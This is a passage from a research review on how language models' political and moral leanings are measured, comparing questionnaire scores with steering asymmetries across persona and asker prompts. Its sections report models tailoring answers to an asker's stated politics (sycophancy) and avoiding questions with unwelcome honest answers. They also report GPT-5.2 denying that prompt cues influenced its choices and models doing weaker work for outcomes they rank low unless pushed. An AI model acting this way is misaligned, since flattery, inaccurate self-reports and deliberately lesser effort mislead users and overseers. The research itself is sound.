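But the percentages also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. Suppose three models score −6, −4 and −2, and a change of phrasing moves each score up or down by 0.3. The variance between models is 2.67 and the variance from phrasing is 0.09, so differences between models account for 97% of the total. If the researchers instead use personas that move each score up or down by 6 points, the variance from the prompt is 36 and differences between models account for only 7%, even though the models differ from each other as much as before.

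This is why Bućan and colleagues, who varied the persona, attributed less than 3% of the variation to differences between models. Both results can be correct. Sakhawat and colleagues changed only the opening question, not the statements or the order of the options, and in every condition a system prompt told the model that it was answering an academic research survey.

Other kinds of variation have larger effects. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) rephrased the Political Compass statements themselves. Only one of five models showed a reliable difference between Spanish and English on the economic axis with the official wording, but four did with the new wording. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had 11 models write passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. In the neutral passages, language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation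 and the choice of model for 12%. However, 88% of the total variation was between responses to the same combination of model, language and topic.

Models often give the same answers when the prompt changes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, using a direct question and four other ways of prompting. In 118 of the 216 pairings of model and issue, the model's stance was the same under all five prompts. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) first told models to pretend to be a US voter, then dropped the role or asked them to answer "as an LLM". The same models looked similarly partisan each time.

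### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

A stable score can still fail to predict what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tested their behaviour. For example, they used a card game to measure risk-taking, and they measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

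About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, and chance would give 50%. The largest models did somewhat better, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

The analysis may make the questionnaires look worse than they are, because its results for individual models come from comparing repeated runs of the same model under different settings. A perfectly stable trait would give the same score in every run, so the score could not predict anything. Psychologists find correlations by comparing different people, and the nearest equivalent is comparing different models.

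Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles and tested whether the models' questionnaire scores predicted their errors. None of the scores predicted the errors significantly. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because a study of 26 models with mostly similar politics could easily miss a moderate one. The errors were also measured against ratings of whole news outlets, which were wrong for some individual articles.

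Han and colleagues also found that telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. Many persona experiments have the persona fill in a questionnaire, so they can show that a model describes a character's views correctly but not that it would act on them.

### Changing who asks

Most audits also don't vary who appears to be asking. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) found mostly small differences in answers when users added statements such as "I am a Republican". *Political Bias Audits*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel (April 2026), found much larger differences.

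The study collected 30,990 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Its main comparison used the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows how often a model's answer was closer to real Democrats' answers than to real Republicans'.

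| Stated asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 points, and the progressive asker raised it by 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each model moved toward the stated party's answers. On average, the models moved 0.081 toward Republicans and 0.010 toward Democrats, so the rightward movement was 8.0 times as large.

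They argue that the default prompt already implies an asker who expects left-leaning answers. Specifying a progressive asker then changes the answers little, because the model was already answering someone like that. On this reading, a standard audit partly measures how the model adapts to the auditor.

### How much of the asymmetry is limited room

As with political personas, models that start on the left have less room to move left. The ranges in the table imply that the progressive asker moved each model roughly 40% to 70% of the way to 100%, and the conservative asker moved each one roughly 40% to 80% of the way to 0%. These ranges overlap heavily, so there is little clear asymmetry.

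The Wasserstein distances are harder to convert into shares of the possible change. For the 30 most partisan questions, the average distance from Democrats' answers was 0.255 with no stated asker, 0.188 with the progressive asker and 0.724 with the conservative one. If the distance could range from 0 to 1, the progressive asker produced 26% of the possible decrease and the conservative asker 63% of the possible increase.

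However, no model could reach a distance of 0, because each gave a single answer to each question, while real Democrats disagree among themselves. If 80% of Democrats answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that answers yes is still 0.20 away from them. If the lowest possible average was 0.15, the shift with the progressive asker was 64% of the possible decrease. The highest possible distance would also be below 1, so the shift with the conservative asker would be a larger share of the possible increase too. GPT-5 probably started close to its minimum, since its distance was 0.172 by default and 0.186 with the progressive asker. The limited room to move closer to Democrats therefore explains much of the eightfold difference, but exactly how much depends on how strongly Democrats agreed on each question.

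### A correlation that partly builds itself

Törnberg and Schimmel recognise that limited room affects their results, and they use it to argue against the explanation that models resist conservative cues. Across the six models, those that leaned further left by default tended to shift further right (r = 0.80). They reason that a model with a fixed ideology should move less when its lean is strong.

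Some of this correlation would appear whether or not the models' final positions depended on their defaults, because the shift is the difference between the two, which makes the default part of both quantities being correlated. If final positions were unrelated to defaults but varied by the same amount, models that started further left would still tend to show larger shifts, and the expected correlation would be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

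In the published averages for the 30 most partisan questions, the closer a model was to Democrats by default, the further the conservative asker moved it (r = 0.83). But the correlation between a model's default closeness to Democrats and its final distance from them is only 0.55, which could easily arise by chance among six models. The published correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.98.

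The reasoning about fixed ideology also has a gap, because a model could lean strongly in its default responses and still adapt completely when it knows that the asker disagrees. Models may also differ in how well they follow cues. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had the largest drops in Democrat-leaning answers.

### What models report about the default asker

For more direct evidence, Törnberg and Schimmel had each model name the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear" for the same 30 questions, then give its own. With no stated asker, models said the asker wanted the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. The figure was 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

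The models could instead have inferred what the researcher wants from their own answers. If a model treats an answer as correct and assumes that a researcher wants correct answers, it will report that the researcher wants that answer. The 75% would then come from the model's own leaning, not from its assumptions about the asker's politics.

When the models described the default asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. But they rated this person's politics 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint, so they did not see the default asker as a progressive. Asking about the asker's wishes and the model's opinion in separate conversations would at least prevent one answer from influencing the other.

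Another objection is that the model may read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, in which case the experiment would test persona prompts. Results from two milder prompts suggest that this isn't the full explanation. In one, the asker worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and in the other at the progressive Center for American Progress. Neither prompt is easily read as assigning the model a role, yet the same asymmetry appeared in a weaker form.

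Three other prompts provide the best evidence that the leftward lean doesn't depend on an academic asker. On the 30 questions, the models' average distance from Democrats rose by 0.035 when the asker was "an ordinary American" and by 0.032 when the asker was a retiree, and it fell by 0.008 for a student. The conservative asker raised it by 0.469. If models leaned left mainly to please a researcher, replacing the researcher with a retiree should have made a much larger difference. The study shows that models adapt strongly to an asker who states a political identity, but adapting to the asker probably explains only a small part of the default lean.

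### The inferred asker in persona experiments

Persona prompts have the same problem because they specify who is answering, but usually leave the model to infer who is asking. When models described the default asker, they cited the multiple-choice format as a clue in 91% of their descriptions, and many persona experiments use that format.

Suppose that real farmers score 80 on a conservatism scale and that a model scores 40 by default and 70 when playing a farmer. The 10-point error toward the default could reflect the model's own values. Or the model may know farmers' views well and be portraying a farmer who tones them down for a university researcher. Real people also adjust their answers to an interviewer, so the portrayal could even be accurate if the human answers came from interviews.

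The persona can also be a clue about the asker, since a prompt that begins "You are a Republican" suggests that its writer wants Republican answers. A model trying to please the writer will give the same answers as one that is only playing the role, so high fidelity to the persona is ambiguous too.

Researchers could separate these effects by testing each persona with several askers. The model would play the farmer for a researcher, another farmer and a progressive activist, then answer the same three askers with no persona. If the farmer's score rises from 70 to 80 when another farmer asks, the original error came from the inferred asker. If the score stays at 70 whoever asks, accommodation is a poor explanation, but a pull toward the default is still possible.

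## Whether steering asymmetries reveal more than self-report

A steering asymmetry is a better guide to a model's default values than a questionnaire only if it stays roughly the same when researchers reword the prompt, agrees with other measures of the same value, and predicts what the model does without a persona prompt. Prediction matters most, because two measures can be stable and agree while sharing the same fault. Questionnaires are reasonably stable, at least for the direction of a political leaning, but they have predicted behaviour poorly.

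Steering asymmetries do not rely on the model describing itself, but indirect measures can fail too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a word-association test in which GPT-4o strongly linked men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs.

### Personas with unlikely combinations of traits

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, compared steerability directly with survey answers. They used the same Pew polls as Santurkar and colleagues. For each of three pairs of groups (liberals and conservatives, Black and white Americans, men and women), they chose 20 stances on which the two groups differed sharply and combined each stance with both groups. A liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is a likely combination, while a liberal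 who wants a much larger military is an unlikely, or "incongruous", one. In the Pew data, though, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

Seven models wrote 50 statements as each persona. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposite stances each statement supported, and its labels closely matched those of human raters. The table shows the average percentage of statements that supported the requested stance.

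| Topic | Stance with no group | Stance with likely group | Stance with unlikely group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The difference between the last two columns averages 9.7 points. A pull toward the model's default on the issue doesn't easily explain this gap, because both personas hold the same stance and so are equally far from that default. Naming a group likely to hold the stance made almost no difference to the score, while naming an unlikely group lowered it. The loss was larger for stances on which the two groups disagreed more (R² = 0.325). Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise, writing what most members of the group think even when the prompt gives this member a different view. Such an error shows how a model represents liberals or women rather than what its own default values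 are. The same tendency may contribute to models' difficulty in role-playing authoritarian leftists.

The researchers also asked each model the original survey questions without a persona, then checked which of the two opposite stances it was easier to steer toward. The steerability score measures where the statements end up, not how far they move, so if a model is pulled toward its default, the stance matching its survey answer should be easier to reach. That stance was easier only 51.5% of the time. Across models and stances, survey answers explained just 1.8% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018).

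The two measures disagree sharply, but neither was compared with the models' behaviour in other tasks, so the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. The steering scores also varied little. GPT-3.5 averaged between 98% and 100% when the prompt named no group, so a single statement out of 50 could decide which stance counted as easier. The survey answers were noisy too, because models of that period often favoured an option for its label.

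The sample was also fairly small, with at most 210 comparisons from thirty questions and seven models. By this reference's own calculation, the result is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 58%, or a wider range if the models tend to agree with one another. The data are therefore evidence against a strong link but can't rule out a weak one. The models were GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and Tulu 2, all of which are now old.

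One result in the study looks like a trained leaning. The Llama 2 chat models were trained on human preferences, while some Tulu models, built on the same base, were trained only to imitate example answers. The chat models scored 87.0 on the stance that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society, compared with 71.6 for the imitation-trained models, but both scored 76.8 on the opposite stance. Across stances, the chat models' advantage was largest on those common among liberals and women. However, the two sets of models were also trained on different data, so the type of training may not be the cause.

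### Matched pushes in moral choices

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, by Phil Blandfort and colleagues, tests newer models with pairs of cues that differ only in the option they favour. It covers GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, and the models answer both with and without reasoning first.

The models faced three kinds of choice. In the triage task, they chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in sex, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The second task came from BBQ, a test of social bias. A model might read about a grandmother and grandson trying to book a taxi and have to say which was uncomfortable with the phone, although the text doesn't indicate which. The third task came from DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts, such as whether an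 injured footballer should play in a decisive match.

The seven cues, each in two versions, included a survey result, the user's own preference, an emotional appeal, three worked examples and a persona prompt such as "You are a poor person". The table shows how often a significant asymmetry appeared in conditions where the model had no detectable default preference. In the last column, a negative correlation means models were easier to move away from their default preference, and a positive correlation means they were easier to move further toward it.

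| Task | Neutral conditions | Share with asymmetry | Share after correction for multiple tests | Correlation between default and asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 135 | 44.4% | 43.0% | +0.26 |
| BBQ | 28 | 39.3% | 28.6% | −0.37 |
| DailyDilemmas | 147 | 8.8% | 3.4% | −0.36 |

The triage figure is reliable, but the BBQ figure is based on only 28 neutral conditions, of which 8 to 11 were asymmetric. Across all 1,498 conditions, neutral or not, the strength of the default preference explained about 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry, so knowing only the default would not have let a researcher predict much of it.

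The change of sign between tasks is less certain. In one appendix, where asymmetry is measured toward the preferred value, the correlation for DailyDilemmas is only 0.07. In another, the correlation for triage is not significant among conditions with a clear default preference.

The most vivid case is Grok, which, without reasoning, saved men and women about equally often by default. When Blandfort and colleagues told it that it was male, nothing changed, but when they told it that it was female, it chose to save women 99% of the time. A questionnaire showing that Grok was even-handed between the sexes would not have revealed this asymmetry.

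### What an asymmetry contains

Rewriting the log-odds formula for asymmetry helps show what such a result can mean. If L₀ is the log-odds that a model chooses option B by default, and L_A and L_B are the log-odds after pushes toward A and B, then

s(B) − s(A) = L_A + L_B − 2L₀ = 2(M − L₀)

where M is the midpoint between the two pushed positions. The asymmetry is twice the distance from the default to that midpoint.

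Because the default enters the asymmetry with a minus sign, any random error in measuring the default pushes the correlations in the table downward. The same problem affected the correlation in Törnberg and Schimmel's study of inferred askers. Some of the negative correlation on BBQ and DailyDilemmas could therefore come from measurement error rather than a real tendency to give way on strong preferences.

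The midpoint between the log-odds under two opposing personas can naturally be read as the model's position when researchers press it equally from both sides. Grok's log-odds of saving women were about 0 under the male persona and ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 under the female one. The midpoint is 2.3, or saving women 91% of the time. One could read this as a strong preference for saving women, despite Grok's neutral default.

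That reading assumes that the two persona instructions are equally strong. If Grok has learned that women favour their own sex more than men do, "female" is the stronger instruction, even though the wording is symmetrical. Training that discourages favouritism toward men could produce the same result. Researchers would need to ask real men and women the same questions to find out whether either persona is inaccurate.

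The BBQ results show that the two measures can suggest opposite conclusions about the same models. When a question asked who had a negative trait, such as forgetfulness, models chose the low-income person over the high-income one 68% of the time. Cues favouring the high-income answer lowered this to 49%, while cues favouring the low-income answer raised it only to 71%. The default answers look prejudiced, but the models were easier to steer away from the prejudice than towards it, which looks like reluctance to express it. Both may be real, since a model could learn the association from its training text and the reluctance from post-training. Which one counts as the model's value depends on whether "value" refers to its usual answers or to what the Assistant persona would endorse.

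### Stability across wordings and cues

Asymmetries can persist when the prompt is reworded. In the triage task, GPT-5.2 saved the young over the old 57% of the time by default. Blandfort and colleagues then added a statement of the user's preference, testing the original wording and ten variants, including one in capitals and one with typing errors. The rate rose to between 79% and 94% when the user preferred the young, and to between 63% and 78% even when the user preferred the old.

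Grok was less consistent. By default, it saved the young 90% of the time. With a stated preference for the old, the rate was 91% in the original wording but fell to 73% in a passive construction. Testing only the original wording could therefore have suggested that Grok couldn't be steered.

The type of cue can change which direction is easier to steer a model. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were generally easier to steer toward saving the poor, but worked examples favouring either group moved them toward saving the rich. GPT-5.2 saved the rich 15% of the time by default, 40% after examples that favoured the poor and 48% after examples that favoured the rich. If the asymmetry came from a settled preference about wealth, it should have favoured the same group whatever the type of cue.

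In their written reasoning, models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule in the task and tried to work it out, which may explain why examples had an unusual effect. If so, an asymmetry can reflect a guess about what the researcher wants, just as a questionnaire answer can.

Simply mentioning a group can also change a model's answer. For Llama without reasoning, a sentence about a survey in which one group listened to more jazz had a larger effect than a sentence about a survey of whom people preferred to save. The other models responded much more to relevant than to irrelevant information.

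Two more realistic trials with GPT-5.2, again without reasoning, show why one asymmetry is hard to interpret alone. In one, set in an emergency ward, the model was nearly neutral between patients who arrived by private ambulance and patients who walked in from a bus terminal, choosing the bus terminal patients 47% of the time. It chose them 81% of the time when the chief of emergency medicine preferred them, and 88% of the time when the chief preferred the ambulance patients. This looks like a hidden preference for poorer patients.

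In a visa-office scenario, the model chose applicants linked to a Christian parish over applicants linked to an Islamic centre 89% of the time. A precedent favouring the Christian applicants cut this to 11%, and a precedent favouring the Muslim applicants raised it to 98%. Each precedent shifted the model's choices away from the group it favoured, as if the model were correcting for an unfair instruction. This tendency could distort a steering asymmetry regardless of the model's attitude to either group. Each trial covered only 35 pairings.

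The case for steering asymmetries is that they expose regular behaviour that default answers miss. Few people would have predicted from GPT-5.2's default that asking it to favour the old would make it save more of the young. The case against treating asymmetries as evidence of values is that each result also depends on the cue, what the model infers from it, and how strongly the model resists pressure in general. Blandfort and colleagues cautiously describe their method as a probe of choices under matched pressure, not a direct measure of values.

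### Denials of influence

The study also tested whether models could report these effects. After some choices, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had succeeded. In some conditions, a cue had significantly backfired, moving choices away from the option it favoured. In 78% of the trials from those conditions, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

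This finding is mainly about GPT-5.2, which supplied 5,100 of the 5,200 trials. DeepSeek acknowledged the effect in 92 of its 100 trials. GPT-5.2 also often denied being influenced when a cue had worked as intended, in 69% of such trials on triage and 21% on BBQ.

Many of the denials may have been true. Suppose a cue raises how often a model saves the young from 57% to 70%. The cue may have changed only 13 answers in 100, and the model could correctly say that it made no difference to the other 87. The backfire appears only across the whole set of trials, so the 78% is not a rate of false reports. The question was also about the cause of one choice, and a model could judge that poorly but still describe its general values accurately.

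### Models with a known default

A cleaner test is to train a leaning into a model and see whether steering reveals it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They used everyday decisions between two actions that fit opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism. They trained separate copies toward each end of six such values.

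The models' default shifted almost completely toward the trained side early in training, even on new topics. As training continued, the models also became harder to steer toward the opposite side. When multiple-choice steering failed, they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested. In this setting, someone who saw only the failures could have inferred the models' default and which way the researchers had trained them.

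But unwillingness explains only a minority of the failures. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of the two actions matched a described value, without asking them to adopt it. This ability declined along with steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, the model could no longer identify the matching action. On a smaller set, the model recognised it but didn't choose it, which fits refusal better. Some models that no longer picked the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too.

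The researchers then took Llama models whose steerability had fallen almost to zero and trained them only to recognise which action matched which value. Steerability rose above 90% on new questions, while the trained default largely remained. The models would then have shown little asymmetry in a steering test despite still leaning heavily to one side, so weak asymmetry is poor evidence of a neutral default. Because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, practice on a closely related task may explain part of the recovery.

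Steering a network's internal activity can also have asymmetric effects when a trait or preference is already near its limit. When Gilg and colleagues altered Gemma's internal preference signal for one of two harmless tasks, lowering the signal could completely control the choice, but raising it had only a small effect. They suggest that the model already valued most such tasks highly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) similarly found that behaviours typical of the default assistant barely changed when researchers steered the network toward them. Steering toward a trait may fail because the model already has the trait or because it can't produce it, and only the model's default behaviour distinguishes the two.

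### Choices made without a persona

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Gu, Wang and Han, applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states in the abstract with its decisions in detailed scenarios. Such work offers a standard for testing both questionnaires and steering asymmetries.

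Self-report does better against this standard than its critics might expect, if models aren't forced to choose between values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then decide what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. With forced choices in both parts, Llama 3.1 405B's two value rankings correlated at only about 0.2. When the models could call two values equal or say that the answer depended on the situation, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

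Allowing the same neutral answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below because few decisive choices remained to build a ranking from. The apparent gap between what models say and what they do therefore depends heavily on which answers researchers allow.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried steering each model toward its own stated ranking by placing the ranking in the system prompt. If the ranking described the model's values, the prompt should not have made the model's choices match it less well. For many models it did, and for Claude models it did so consistently. A prompt can evidently disturb a model's choices even when it matches the model's stated ranking, so poor steering does not necessarily indicate conflicting values.

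These dilemmas are still hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the scenarios in *Alignment Revisited*, and it applies equally to the triage task, where no real lives are at stake. The paper's own experiments assigned no persona and required 20 models to choose between two tasks and then begin the one they chose.

The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that, with other features equal, they would choose a question without this feature over one with it about 86% of the time. All 20 models also favoured explaining concepts and avoided giving ethical judgments. This complicates research on default values, because both moral questionnaires and triage tasks make models answer the kind of question they tend to avoid when they have a choice.

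Even a good measure of choices may not predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The resulting rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.

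Judges who didn't know which outcome the work was for preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work. The work was also worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful outcome, so the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund.

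Other measures of behaviour give different results. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), predictions based on preferences estimated from direct questions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would earn for itself in a game. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences matched donation advice and patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A measure of default values should be tested against several kinds of behaviour, because it may fail to predict one and still predict others.

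None of this work compares how well steering asymmetries and questionnaires predict the same unprompted choices. A researcher could do so by collecting a model's questionnaire answers on many topics and measuring its asymmetry on each topic with several personas and cues. The model would then choose between real tasks on those topics without a persona, such as which of two opposing opinion articles to write. The researcher would then check whether adding the asymmetries to the questionnaire answers improves predictions of the model's choices on new topics.

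An asymmetry is calculated partly from the default response, so it could predict unprompted choices merely by repeating information the researcher already has. The comparison should therefore also include the default, measured in separate runs, so that any improvement comes from the midpoint between the two pushed positions. If the midpoint doesn't improve the predictions, the extra information in asymmetries probably concerns how models react to cues rather than what they choose without them.
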